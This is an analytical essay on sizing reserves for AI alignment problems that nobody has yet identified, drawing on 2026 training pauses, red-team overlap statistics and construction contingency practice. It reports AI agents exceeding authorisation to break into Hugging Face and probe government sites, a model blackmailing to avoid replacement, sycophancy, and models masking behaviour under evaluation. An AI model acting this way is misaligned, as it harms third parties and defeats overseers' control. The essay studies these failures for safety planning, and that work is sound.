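# Budgeting reserves for AI alignment problems that no one has yet identified

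## What it means to reserve for problems not yet identified

A reserve for unidentified alignment problems is computing capacity, staff time or calendar time that an AI developer sets aside at the start of a project to repair faults in a system's behaviour that it expects to find but cannot yet name. Insurance companies and builders of large public works have kept reserves against unidentified problems for decades. AI developers began considering the question later, and the events of summer 2026 at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, left an unusually detailed public record of the consequences such faults can have.

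Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend and stay responsive to human oversight. Compute is processing capacity, which depends on how many specialised chips a developer can run and for how long. A training run is a computation, often lasting weeks or months, that adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model does its tasks well. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for the results the developer wanted. Inference is running a model to produce output. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference because the model must produce output each time it attempts a task.

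### Two pauses at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) exceeded their authorisation during an internal security evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, on 7 August, OpenAI concluded from early tests that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety policy. OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had widened its monitoring and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused development over safety.

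The large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It also said that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Within weeks, OpenAI paused again, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after monitors caught a research model gaining limited internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, which reports OpenAI's own account from November. Coverage at the time instead linked the pause to incidents that summer in which agents took actions on US government websites that no one had asked for. During the same pause, OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company's head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet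 the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against unauthorised behaviour.

In mid-August Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it, too, had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after incidents reported in late July, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

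### What the pauses cost, and why

The most visible loss is calendar time, though even that is not fully documented. OpenAI did not reply when reporters asked when the first two-week pause began, according to Shepparton News. The largest run was idle for at least the ten days between the announcement and the restart, and the second pause lasted another eleven days.

Most of the staff time went into rebuilding the research environments. Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if the run could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Engineers reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume, and on 18 August a significant number were still paused. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for either.

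In OpenAI's new monitoring, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every fragment of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI put the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, with wide variation between workloads. The overhead as a share of the company's total compute depends on how much of that total is monitored. If monitored inference made up a tenth of the total, for example, the overhead would be 2%. OpenAI has not disclosed the proportion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, though a spokesperson said customers would not pay for the monitoring.

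The only dollar figure comes from outside experts, who told Fortune in early August that the compute for investigating the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That range excludes the idle weeks and the engineering, which may well have cost more than the compute.

The two causes of these costs differ in a way that matters for budgeting. OpenAI had written down the cyber threshold in advance, so Astra's cyber capability was a problem it had already identified. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires that once a model under development reaches a Critical threshold, safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whatever the plans for release. Most of that document dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Such clauses are common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*,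 a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability arrives before the protections against it.

So far as the public record shows, the agents' behaviour in July was not an identified problem. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run that used tools. The agents had been cooperating for months beforehand, apparently without the company's knowledge.

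Some of the spending can be traced to a single event in each case. The immediate stop in the research clusters followed the July incident, and the rule that monitors must cover all of Astra's tool use, both during training and testing and outside them, followed the finding of 7 August. But the two-week pause and the hold on the largest run served two purposes, since a hardened cluster protects against both a more capable model and one that misbehaves. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". So nobody outside the company can use the two weeks to measure what one unlisted problem costs, and people inside probably couldn't divide the time between the two purposes either.

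### Reserve, safety margin and research budget

An unidentified problem is a failure mode that no one has listed when the developer sets the budget, although the developer expects some such failures. A reserve is the compute, staff time or calendar time that the developer holds back to deal with these problems after they are found. Two other kinds of safety spending look similar but serve different purposes.

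A safety margin is the distance a developer keeps between what a system may do and the point where it is thought to become dangerous. OpenAI kept one in August, when it applied its strictest security to Astra on preliminary evidence, more than three weeks before it confirmed that the model had reached that point. It kept another at launch by restricting Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. A margin makes a system less useful and blocks some legitimate work. It also makes a fault less likely to do harm while engineers look for the cause, but they still need time and chips to fix it.

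An ordinary safety research budget pays for known work. OpenAI's August post lists much of this work, such as better reward models, training for honesty, and wider test coverage. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of compute for alignment research is also for known work. A manager who ends the year with half the research budget unspent has probably failed at something, but leaving half the reserve unspent may just mean that few unexpected problems came up. Each fault that good research finds also becomes a new claim on the reserve.

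The monitoring overhead shows how a cost can move from the reserve to the ordinary budget. In August it was an unplanned consequence of problems that had just surfaced, which is what a reserve is for. In the plan for the next model it is a known expense, so it belongs in the ordinary budget. A developer that kept charging it to the reserve would have nothing left there when a new problem appeared.

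A developer that is willing to stop may not need a reserve. OpenAI stopped without any visible sign of one. Neither its August post nor its September post mentions time or compute set aside beforehand, so its plan probably had not allowed for the delay. The company did the work anyway, and Astra was on the market by the second week of September.

That willingness held in August, but it may not hold under worse conditions. The Next Web reported that Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort genuine but said its staying power would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman acknowledged that shifting focus to safety would have a cost. A reserve lets the developer accept part of that cost early, before it knows which launch a repair will disrupt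 or which rival could gain from the disruption. This seems the stronger position, although the events of summer 2026 do not prove it.

The reserve then has to be kept until someone needs it. Raiding a reserve means spending it on another purpose or releasing it before the period of risk it covers has passed. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of compute that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Using any chips held idle that week for an unidentified problem would have been the obvious way to ease the shortage. Early release is less conspicuous. A manager who treated the restart of the large run on 28 August as the end of the trouble, and gave back the remaining time, would have had nothing left when the second pause began 23 days later.

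### Three degrees of ignorance

How much a planner can estimate depends on how little anyone knows about the problem.

A listed risk of unknown size is an event that someone has described without knowing whether it will happen, when, or how much work it will bring. Astra's cyber capability was such a risk. The policy defined a model as reaching the Critical level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a stated goal. A planner in 2025 could not have known that Astra would reach that level in August 2026, but could have asked security engineers how long it would take to harden the research clusters for such a model and put a range in the schedule.

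A known type of problem in an unknown form is harder to budget for. Developers expect reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without achieving the intended result, but they cannot say which task will provoke it next or what form it will take. The July incident seems to fit here too. People already worried that agents might exceed their authority, and OpenAI was monitoring some of its work for this, but the form was a surprise, with many agents cooperating over months. A planner can count past cases of such problems and project a rate, but past repairs are a weak guide to the cost of the next one.

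No one can give a current example of a type of problem that no one has described, because describing it would move it into another class. The evidence that such types exist is indirect. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* discusses structured, evidence-based arguments that a training run is safe. It concedes that these arguments are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced the September pause, it said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as other issues emerged. OpenAI did not name those issues.

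A useful test for this last class is whether an existing description of the problem would let an engineer estimate the repair. A sceptic can argue that the class is empty because any new fault will fit under some old heading, such as "the model did something it was not asked to do", but a heading that broad does not help set a budget. The test leaves the boundary between an unknown form and an undescribed type blurred, and two careful people could place the July incident on different sides of it. This matters little in practice, because in both cases the specific failure is missing from the list and counts as an unidentified problem. The important distinction for accounting is between unidentified problems and listed risks, and large engineering projects already make it by keeping a separate management reserve for whatever is not on the list.

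### Size, form and protection

The right size for a reserve depends on how many problems remain to be found and what each will cost to repair. The public evidence for estimating either is a handful of pauses, none fully documented. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in response to the August pause that a lab should get enough time to meet a safety bar rather than a fixed delay. If work resumes only when the lab meets that bar, no reserve can be guaranteed to be sufficient, and the sensible aim is a stated probability that it will be.

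The developer also has to choose what form the reserve takes, because compute, staff and calendar time are not freely interchangeable. More chips would not obviously have shortened the August pause, when there was a shortage of engineers who could check and rebuild each workload. A compute reserve in the same clusters as the fault may also be unavailable when it is needed for the repair. OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads to its new environments ahead of the rest, which implies that some of them had been waiting along with everything else.

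The remaining step is to protect the reserve with rules for who may spend it, on what evidence, and when the unspent part goes back. It needs this protection because a reserve for unidentified problems has no engineer waiting to use it and no deadline, while every other claim on the same chips has both.

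## Estimating how many problems remain undiscovered

Nobody can directly observe how many problems remain undiscovered. A developer can give good reasons for thinking the number is above zero and can estimate it roughly using methods from ecology and software testing, but the estimates are less reliable than those reasons.

### Why expect problems that no one has named

The argument has three premises. Earlier models surprised the people who built them, the next model will differ in ways that affect its behaviour, and testing before release does not find every problem.

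Five cases from 2025 and 2026 support the first premise. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported the results of fine-tuning GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, by training it further on a narrow set of examples, in this case 6,000 pieces of code with security holes. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans. It did this about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions. The team called this emergent misalignment. Hardly anyone seems to have predicted it, since researchers the team polled before publication rated the results as highly surprising.

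On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. It began withdrawing the update three days later. Researchers had been writing about sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, since at least 2022. But OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before the release, and it released the update even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

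In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in a test with a fictional scenario. Emails in the scenario indicated that a new system would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. Steve Omohundro had predicted in 2008 that goal-directed systems would try to preserve themselves, and Anthropic's testers were looking for such behaviour when they found it.

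Two months later, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a trait through data that has no visible connection to it. They gave a model a liking for owls and had it produce lists of numbers. A second copy of the same base model, trained on those lists, came to prefer owls too. Nobody seems to have listed this route as a risk beforehand. The fifth case, the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, was a known type of problem that took a new form.

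Someone had already described the type of problem in three of the five cases, but in two of those three the description did not prevent the incident. The cases were chosen because they were surprising, so they cannot be used to estimate a rate. Two are also laboratory findings, which led to papers and did not delay a launch. The five cases do show that surprises kept coming while many people were looking for them.

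The second premise is a reply to the hope that developers have already fixed the worst faults. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews each stage of risk management and concludes that the most advanced AI systems bring qualitatively new challenges, and that rapid technical change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus. This is a general judgement, not a measurement. A more concrete reason to doubt the hope is that developers keep changing the things that produce faults. Newer models work for longer, with more tools and alongside more copies of themselves. GPT-6.1 Astra's greater persistence was one such change.

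On the third premise, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that red teams, the groups that developers assign to search a system for failures, often miss bugs, especially when they have limited access or resources. A search that finds nothing therefore does not show that the risk is low. Results also vary with who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. In ordinary software, inspections find on average only 57% of the defects in code and design documents, according to a literature review cited in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999). There is no such average for AI models, because no one knows how many faults any of them contains.

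The third premise matters less for a reserve, because the developer sets the budget before the search begins. Perfect testing would allow earlier repairs and spare users the harm, but the developer would still have to pay for the engineers and chips that the repairs need.

### Two red teams and the overlap between their lists

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, release them, and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch is an estimate of the share of the lake's fish caught the first time, so a small share suggests that many fish remain uncounted. Software engineers have applied this method, called capture–recapture, to defects since the 1970s.

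Suppose two red teams search the same model without consulting each other. Team A finds 24 problems, Team B finds 18, and 12 are on both lists. Team A has found 12 of Team B's 18, or two-thirds. If Team A is just as good at finding all the other problems, its 24 are two-thirds of the total, and the total is 36. In symbols, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the two counts and *m* for the overlap:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 24 × 18 / 12 = 36

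Together the teams have found 24 + 18 − 12 = 30 distinct problems, so an estimated 6 remain.

The formula needs a correction when the numbers are this small. Douglas Chapman's version adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, which gives 25 × 19 / 13 − 1, or about 35.5. The correction changes little in this case, but it matters when the overlap is small. If the teams shared only 2 problems, the simple formula would give 216 and Chapman's about 157. If they shared none, the simple formula would give no answer, because it divides by the overlap.

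Chance would make the estimate imprecise even if every assumption behind the method held. The usual variance formula for Chapman's estimate gives a standard error of about 3.8 problems in this example, so anything from zero to about 13 undiscovered problems would be consistent with the data.

The assumption that fails most often is that all problems are equally easy to find. Suppose the model has 60 problems, 20 easy and 40 hard. Team A finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, which again makes 24. Team B finds 60% and 15%, again making 18. The overlap will average 10.8 problems, 9.6 easy and only 1.2 hard, so the formula gives a total of 40. The teams have found about 31 distinct problems, so the developer would plan for 9 more when 29 remain.

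An estimate based on the overlap between two teams' findings will be too low when both teams mostly find the same easy problems, because the large overlap makes the search look thorough. If neither team's methods can detect some class of problem, the estimate stays the same however large that class is. But if one team specialises in cyber misuse and the other in flattery, their findings will barely overlap and the estimate will be far too high.

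### Problems that have turned up only once

Developers often have a single stream of reports from users, monitors and testers, and no second team's findings to compare it with. Two other methods use how often each type of problem appears in that stream.

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report will be of a new type is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of reports. If a developer has 200 reports and 10 types have appeared once, the estimated chance is 10/200, or 5%. The reasoning is that a report picked at random from the 200 has a 5% chance of being one of those 10, in which case its type doesn't appear among the other 199. The next report is in much the same position relative to the 200 already seen.

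That 5% figure is useful for budgeting because it is a rate at which new work arrives. A developer who receives 40 reports a month could expect roughly two new types in the next month, and somewhat fewer later as fewer types remain undiscovered. The figure can't be used to work out how many types are left, because either one fairly common missing type or a thousand extremely rare ones could produce it.

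The Chao1 estimate, which the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984, tries to bound the number left. It also uses the types that have appeared exactly twice. With *f*₁ for the types seen once and *f*₂ for those seen twice, the number of unseen types is at least about:

*f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂)

If the 200 reports contain 10 types seen once and 5 seen twice, the result is 100/10, or 10 unseen types. Many types seen once and few seen twice suggest that the search is still early. The search is probably well advanced when most rare types have turned up at least twice.

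Chao designed the formula as a lower bound because no sample can rule out a large number of very rare types. It is accurate as an estimate of the total only if the unseen types are about as rare as those seen once. The result is also sensitive to small changes when counts are low. With 2 doubletons instead of 5, it rises from 10 to 25, and with 10 doubletons it falls to 5. A developer can therefore change the result severalfold by reclassifying a handful of reports.

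### How the estimates have performed in software

The best test of capture–recapture used documents whose defects the experimenters already knew. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used data from experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in which six to eight professionals each searched a requirements document alone. The eight documents each had between 15 and 29 known defects. The researchers formed every possible team of two to six readers and compared each estimator's prediction with the true total.

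With two readers, the three steadiest estimators underestimated the number of defects by a median of 36%, 45% and 52%. With three readers, the median underestimates were still between 28% and 34%. The researchers wanted a typical error within 20% and no extreme outliers, and no estimator achieved this with fewer than four readers. With at least four, the best estimator was one that allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

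These percentages understate the error that matters for a reserve, because the number of defects already found is known and the whole error falls on the number remaining. If a document has 30 defects and two readers find 15, an estimate 36% too low puts the total at about 19. The readers would expect 4 more defects when 15 remain.

Briand and colleagues tried scaling the estimates up by the usual shortfall and advised against it. Scaling brought the median close to the true value but made individual estimates much more variable, multiplying the variance by 3.7 for one two-reader estimator. The scaled estimates were still far too low for some documents and well too high for others. A later inspection study, *Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors*, found that estimators based on sample coverage, which is closely related to Good–Turing, needed the fewest readers to become accurate.

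In fuzzing, a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and records what happens, which is closer to automated red-teaming. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treated each distinct path through a program's code as a species and each input as an animal caught. Böhme ran ten 100-hour campaigns on each of six widely used programs, ranging from 44,000 to 3.5 million lines of code. The table gives the average number of paths found in four of them, with the share of the estimated total in brackets.

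| Program | After 6 hours | After 48 hours | After 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| json | 2,612 (98.7%) | 2,657 (99.9%) | 2,665 (99.9%) |
| ffmpeg | 2,420 (71.8%) | 2,554 (99.3%) | 2,568 (99.6%) |
| openssl | 1,041 (86.3%) | 1,356 (93.3%) | 1,444 (88.6%) |
| libxml2 | 5,071 (57.3%) | 6,672 (67.3%) | 7,656 (66.0%) |

For json, the estimate of the total number of paths was nearly right after six hours. For libxml2, which has many rare paths, the estimate kept rising. The six-hour figures imply a total of about 8,900 paths, and the 48-hour figures imply about 9,900. When Böhme extended the libxml2 campaigns to 800 hours, they found 10,846 paths on average. The earlier estimates correctly showed that many paths remained undiscovered, but understated how many.

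Böhme reports that the Chao1 estimate came within 10% of its own 100-hour value in the first 12 hours for four programs and by 48 hours for the other two. He used the 100-hour value as the true total, but concedes that it may be well below the real number. He also found false plateaus. One campaign on an image library seemed to have levelled off at about 2,000 paths, then jumped to 2,500 after about 65 hours. Such jumps can occur when an input happens to contain a special value that opens up a new part of the program.

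Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, examined week-long campaigns by 11 fuzzers on 32 programs and found no sign of a ceiling on coverage in 31 of them. For most programs, coverage rose in a straight line against the logarithm of time, so each further gain of the same size took about ten times as long as the one before. For all seven estimators they tested, campaigns kept finding new code after reaching the predicted total.

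The cause of the low estimates is still in dispute. One possible explanation is that the formulas assume random sampling, while a fuzzer that reuses its successful inputs finds things faster than random sampling would. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out an experiment to test this by comparing such fuzzers with purely random ones. A later paper by much the same team, *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026), describes existing estimators as unstable and often too high. Underestimates are the more common finding across these studies, but a developer could not count on the estimates always being too low.

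### What changes when the thing searched is an AI model

Capture–recapture assumes that nothing enters or leaves the population between the two searches. This is true of a requirements document, which stays the same while people read it, but a model under development may be trained further between one red team's visit and the next, which removes some faults and adds others. The developer can meet the assumption by freezing one version and having all the teams search it at once, but the estimate then applies only to that version. A reserve set at the start of a project also has to cover faults that later training will introduce. Insurers face a similar problem with claims that arrive years after the event, and they handle it with a development triangle, which tracks how claims from each year accumulate.

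The methods also require someone to decide when two findings are the same problem. Even in the NASA experiments, two people had to go through the lists because readers described the same defect in different ways and in different places. Matching findings is harder with AI. Ordinary security flaws tend to come from specific, isolated mistakes, but *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) points out that it is often difficult to understand why an AI failure occurred. Someone testing Betley's fine-tuned model could have recorded its malicious advice, deception and hostility to humans as three problems, although all three came from training on one set of insecure code.

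Matching errors can change the estimate a lot. If the two hypothetical red teams had missed 4 of their 12 matches, the overlap would have been counted as 8, raising the estimated total from 36 to 54 and the number still to be found from 6 to 20. Treating different problems as the same one lowers the estimate. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that would carry over well to AI. Because no one knows the true total for a large program, the check regroups the same data into longer or shorter time intervals, which should leave a sound estimate roughly unchanged. A developer could do the same with a year of incident reports, grouping them by day and then by week, and distrust any estimate that changed a lot.

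A deeper difficulty is that a model, unlike a fish in a survey, may work out that it is being tested and behave differently. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that advanced models may mask unsafe behaviour during evaluation, so an apparent pass could itself be a symptom. Like problems that neither team can reach, behaviour that a model shows only outside tests adds nothing to either team's list, the overlap or the estimate.

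More searchers would help with ordinary gaps. Automated red-teaming makes it easy to use more than the four readers suggested by the NASA data, but ten agents built on the same model probably share blind spots and would act more like one reader. Teams with different methods, tools and levels of access are more useful. Developers could also plant faults and see what share their teams find, as Harlan Mills suggested for software in 1972. Critics objected that planted defects are easier to find than natural ones, and the same is likely true of faults deliberately trained into a model.

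Counts also treat all problems alike. The break-in at Hugging Face and a tendency to overuse exclamation marks would each add one to the total. A developer can, and probably should, count severe and minor problems separately, but severe ones are few, so the formulas have almost no data on the rarest and worst failures. With three severe types on record, two seen once and one seen twice, Chao1 gives a minimum of 2 undiscovered types, and a single additional report could halve or double that estimate.

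### Whether a rough count is better than none

These difficulties support a serious objection that a figure such as "6 problems remaining" is false precision, and that it could do harm if managers took it as a ceiling. Navaie writes that alignment lacks "actuarial base-rate data, well-defined failure modes, and stationary dynamics". The fish in the lake are a clear unit to count, they stay in the lake, and ecologists have been counting them for a century. Alignment problems, by contrast, have no agreed unit, and the system that produces them changes every few months.

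Navaie makes the point against setting numerical targets like aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and it seems right about those. Nothing in the fuzzing or inspection studies would justify a claim that a model's chance of catastrophe is below some tiny threshold. Navaie also notes that a capable model's possible inputs are effectively unbounded, so no finite set of tests could support such a claim.

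Leaving a reserve out of a project plan amounts to estimating that unidentified problems will require no repair work. The five surprises of 2025 and 2026 show that this is a poor estimate. One that is off by half would still improve the budget, provided the people using it know whether it tends to be too high or too low.

A software engineering study tested this reply directly. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two-person inspections under 48 combinations of conditions, varying how hard the defects were to find and how able the inspectors were. They then checked whether the estimate led to the right decision about inspecting a document a second time. Chapman's version of the estimator did better than the usual practice of never reinspecting. This was a simulation, and never reinspecting is an easy rule to beat, but it corresponds to a budget with no reserve. The estimator beat that rule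 with only two inspectors, even though the NASA data show that its counts are poor with that few.

Asking the searchers what share of the problems they think they have found may be a strong alternative to a formula. Briand and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which inspectors guessed what share of the defects they had found, and the median error of their guesses was zero. Individual guesses can still be far off, and professional document inspectors get more feedback on what they missed than red-teamers do. Collecting both estimates takes little effort. If the formula gives 6 and the testers believe they have found half of the problems, the planner has good reason to budget for more than 6.

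An estimate from two or three teams is best treated as a minimum. The hypothetical developer with 30 known problems should plan for at least 6 more in that version and should not be surprised by 20 more. It also needs a separate allowance for any problems that later training adds.

### The missing records

These estimates depend on someone looking for problems that are not on the list and recording the results. Developers have publicly promised to do very little of this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the published safety policies of 12 AI developers for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They scored each policy on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, with scores from 0% (no mention) to 100% on each criterion.

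Every developer scored between 0% and 10% on commitments to identify unknown risks, whether through open-ended red-teaming or any other process. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 indicate that red-teaming may reveal novel risks, and the chipmaker NVIDIA mentions testing for "emerging risks", but none of the 12 developers describes a process designed to discover new categories of risk. Their policies concentrate on categories chosen in advance, typically two to four, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

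Overall scores were also low, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. But on most subjects a developer could improve by copying a rival. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%. The best score on unknown risks is 10%, so developers have almost nothing to copy there.

The scores measure what companies have promised in one kind of document, and companies may do more in practice. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 research paper but got no credit for it, because the policy they assessed does not mention it. Anthropic replaced that policy, which dates from May 2025, in February 2026. The scoring also involved judgement, and SaferAI had helped G42 write its policy. The results therefore mean that nobody outside the companies can rely on a search taking place, on its being done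 the same way twice, or on its findings being kept, but they do not show that developers fail to look for unfamiliar problems.

Capture–recapture, Good–Turing and Chao1 all depend on repeat reports of the same problem. The records therefore need to show which team made each finding, on which version of the model, and which other teams found it independently. Ordinary bug trackers close a second report as a duplicate, since it is of almost no use for repairing the fault, and bounty schemes that pay only the first finder discourage anyone from filing one.

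## Contingency and management reserve in large projects

Turning a count of undiscovered problems into a budget requires an estimate of what each repair will cost. Managers of large construction, defence and space projects usually skip the count and estimate the money or time directly. Some add up estimates for the risks they can list, while others look at how far similar projects overran. Those overruns include the cost of problems that nobody listed.

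### Two reserves with disputed names

The Project Management Institute's *PMI Lexicon of Project Management Terms* (2024) defines contingency reserve as time or money for "known risks with active response strategies". This reserve is part of the baseline, the approved plan against which managers measure progress, while management reserve is kept outside it. According to the Virginia IT Agency's *Management Reserve*, a glossary entry for state projects, this second reserve covers future situations that are impossible to predict, and a manager who spends it has to change the cost baseline.

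Cost engineers distinguish contingency from management reserve differently. Their professional association, AACE International, says in its glossary, *Recommended Practice No. 10S-90*, that contingency covers uncertain items that "experience shows will likely result, in aggregate, in additional costs". Estimators don't have to name the items. Contingency covers estimating errors and omissions but not major strikes or natural disasters, and the association expects most projects to spend it. AACE's management reserve is mainly for discretionary work outside the project's defined scope.

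The cost of dealing with an unexpected case of reward hacking would come out of management reserve under the Project Management Institute's definition, but probably out of contingency under AACE International's, since experience shows that some such cases will turn up.

The bodies also disagree about who holds each reserve. At the US Department of Energy, the government holds contingency and the contractor holds management reserve. Under the department's *Establishment and Usage of Management Reserve* (2024), the contractor's project manager decides the amount of management reserve, and the government should not direct it. Koellner and Peeples (2024), in *Triage the Sub-Projects*, note that AACE International and private companies use the two terms the other way round. In construction, according to the National Academy of Construction's *Contingency vs. Management Reserves*, the owner usually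 holds management reserve because the owner usually bears the risks that nobody foresaw.

A "10% management reserve" may be held by different people and for different purposes at an Energy Department contractor than at a private builder. The Project Management Institute's distinction is more useful for AI projects because it separates listed risks, which a planner can simulate, from unlisted ones.

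### Sizing a reserve from a list of risks

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for the US Congress, sets out the standard method in its *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide*. Analysts begin with the risk register, the project's list of things that could go wrong, and interview the people who do the work about how likely and how costly each one is. A Monte Carlo simulation then runs through the project thousands of times, drawing a random outcome for every item and adding up the costs. Sorting the totals from lowest to highest gives an S-shaped curve, from which a manager can read the budget that would have been enough in, say, 80% of the runs. The contingency is the gap between that budget and the original estimate.

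Suppose an AI developer lists ten risks to a training project, each with a 20% chance of costing three weeks. The expected loss is 10 × 0.2 × 3, or 6 weeks. A reserve of that size would often be too small, so the developer also needs to know how widely the total varies. Each risk has a standard deviation of 3 × √(0.2 × 0.8), or 1.2 weeks. For *n* such risks with the same correlation *ρ* between every pair, the standard deviation of the total is:

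1.2 × √(*n* × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*])

A correlation of 0 means that whether one risk occurs gives no information about the others, and a correlation of 1 means that either all of them occur or none do. If the total roughly follows a bell curve, the 80% level is 0.84 standard deviations above the expected 6 weeks.

| Correlation between risks | Standard deviation | 80% level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 weeks | 9.2 weeks |
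| 0.3 | 7.3 weeks | 12.1 weeks |
| 0.6 | 9.6 weeks | 14.1 weeks |

The bell curve is an approximation because the real total can only be a multiple of three weeks. If the risks are independent, the exact probability that 9 weeks would be enough is 88%, compared with 68% for 6 weeks.

GAO does not prescribe a confidence level, but it suggests 70% or 80% for high-risk programmes. It notes that many agencies budget to the average of the cost distribution, which usually falls between the 55% and 65% confidence levels. Rothwell's *Cost Contingency as the Standard Deviation of the Cost Estimate for Cost Engineering* found that industry guidelines are consistent with another rule of thumb, a contingency of one standard deviation, which gives about 84% confidence if costs are normally distributed. If an estimator is 80% confident that a cost will fall within 10% of the estimate, the standard deviation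 is 10% divided by 1.28, so the contingency would be about 8%.

The simulation's inputs are usually expert opinions. GAO cites studies in which experts' ranges covered at best 70% of the possible outcomes. One common correction treats an expert's "minimum" and "maximum" as the 15th and 85th percentiles, to allow for outcomes outside that range. GAO also advises interviewers to promise anonymity and keep bosses out of the room, because people who describe a bad case can be labelled troublemakers. An engineer at an AI company who thinks the next model might need three months of repairs could face the same pressure not to say so.

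### What the simulation leaves out

A Monte Carlo simulation can only draw outcomes for the items in its input. An unlisted risk has no probability or cost in the model, so it adds nothing to any run. GAO states that threats no one has identified at the time of the analysis "will not be quantified".

Suppose the project actually faces fifteen risks of the same size, but the team has listed only ten. In the simulation, a 9-week reserve is enough 88% of the time, but the true figure would be about 65%. The error is larger when the team lists fewer risks. A team that listed only five would calculate that about 5 weeks gave it an 80% chance of having enough, so the team that had thought least about what could go wrong would hold the smallest reserve.

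GAO suggests that budgeting to 70% or 80% confidence makes "some provision" for risks unknown at the time. This is true in that money set aside for listed risks may be left over. But the amount set aside depends entirely on the spread of the listed risks. In the ten-risk example, moving from 80% to 90% confidence adds 1.7 weeks, however many unlisted risks there are.

Management reserve is meant to cover risks that no one has identified, but its size is often set largely by custom. GAO reports research showing that programmes typically set aside 5 to 10% of the contract value, and warns that this may be too little for some and too much for others. The Department of Energy wants the figure to be based on "a thorough risk assessment and quantitative analysis". Analysing identified risks gives a reasonable indication of how uncertain a project is in general, but it does not estimate the unidentified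 ones.

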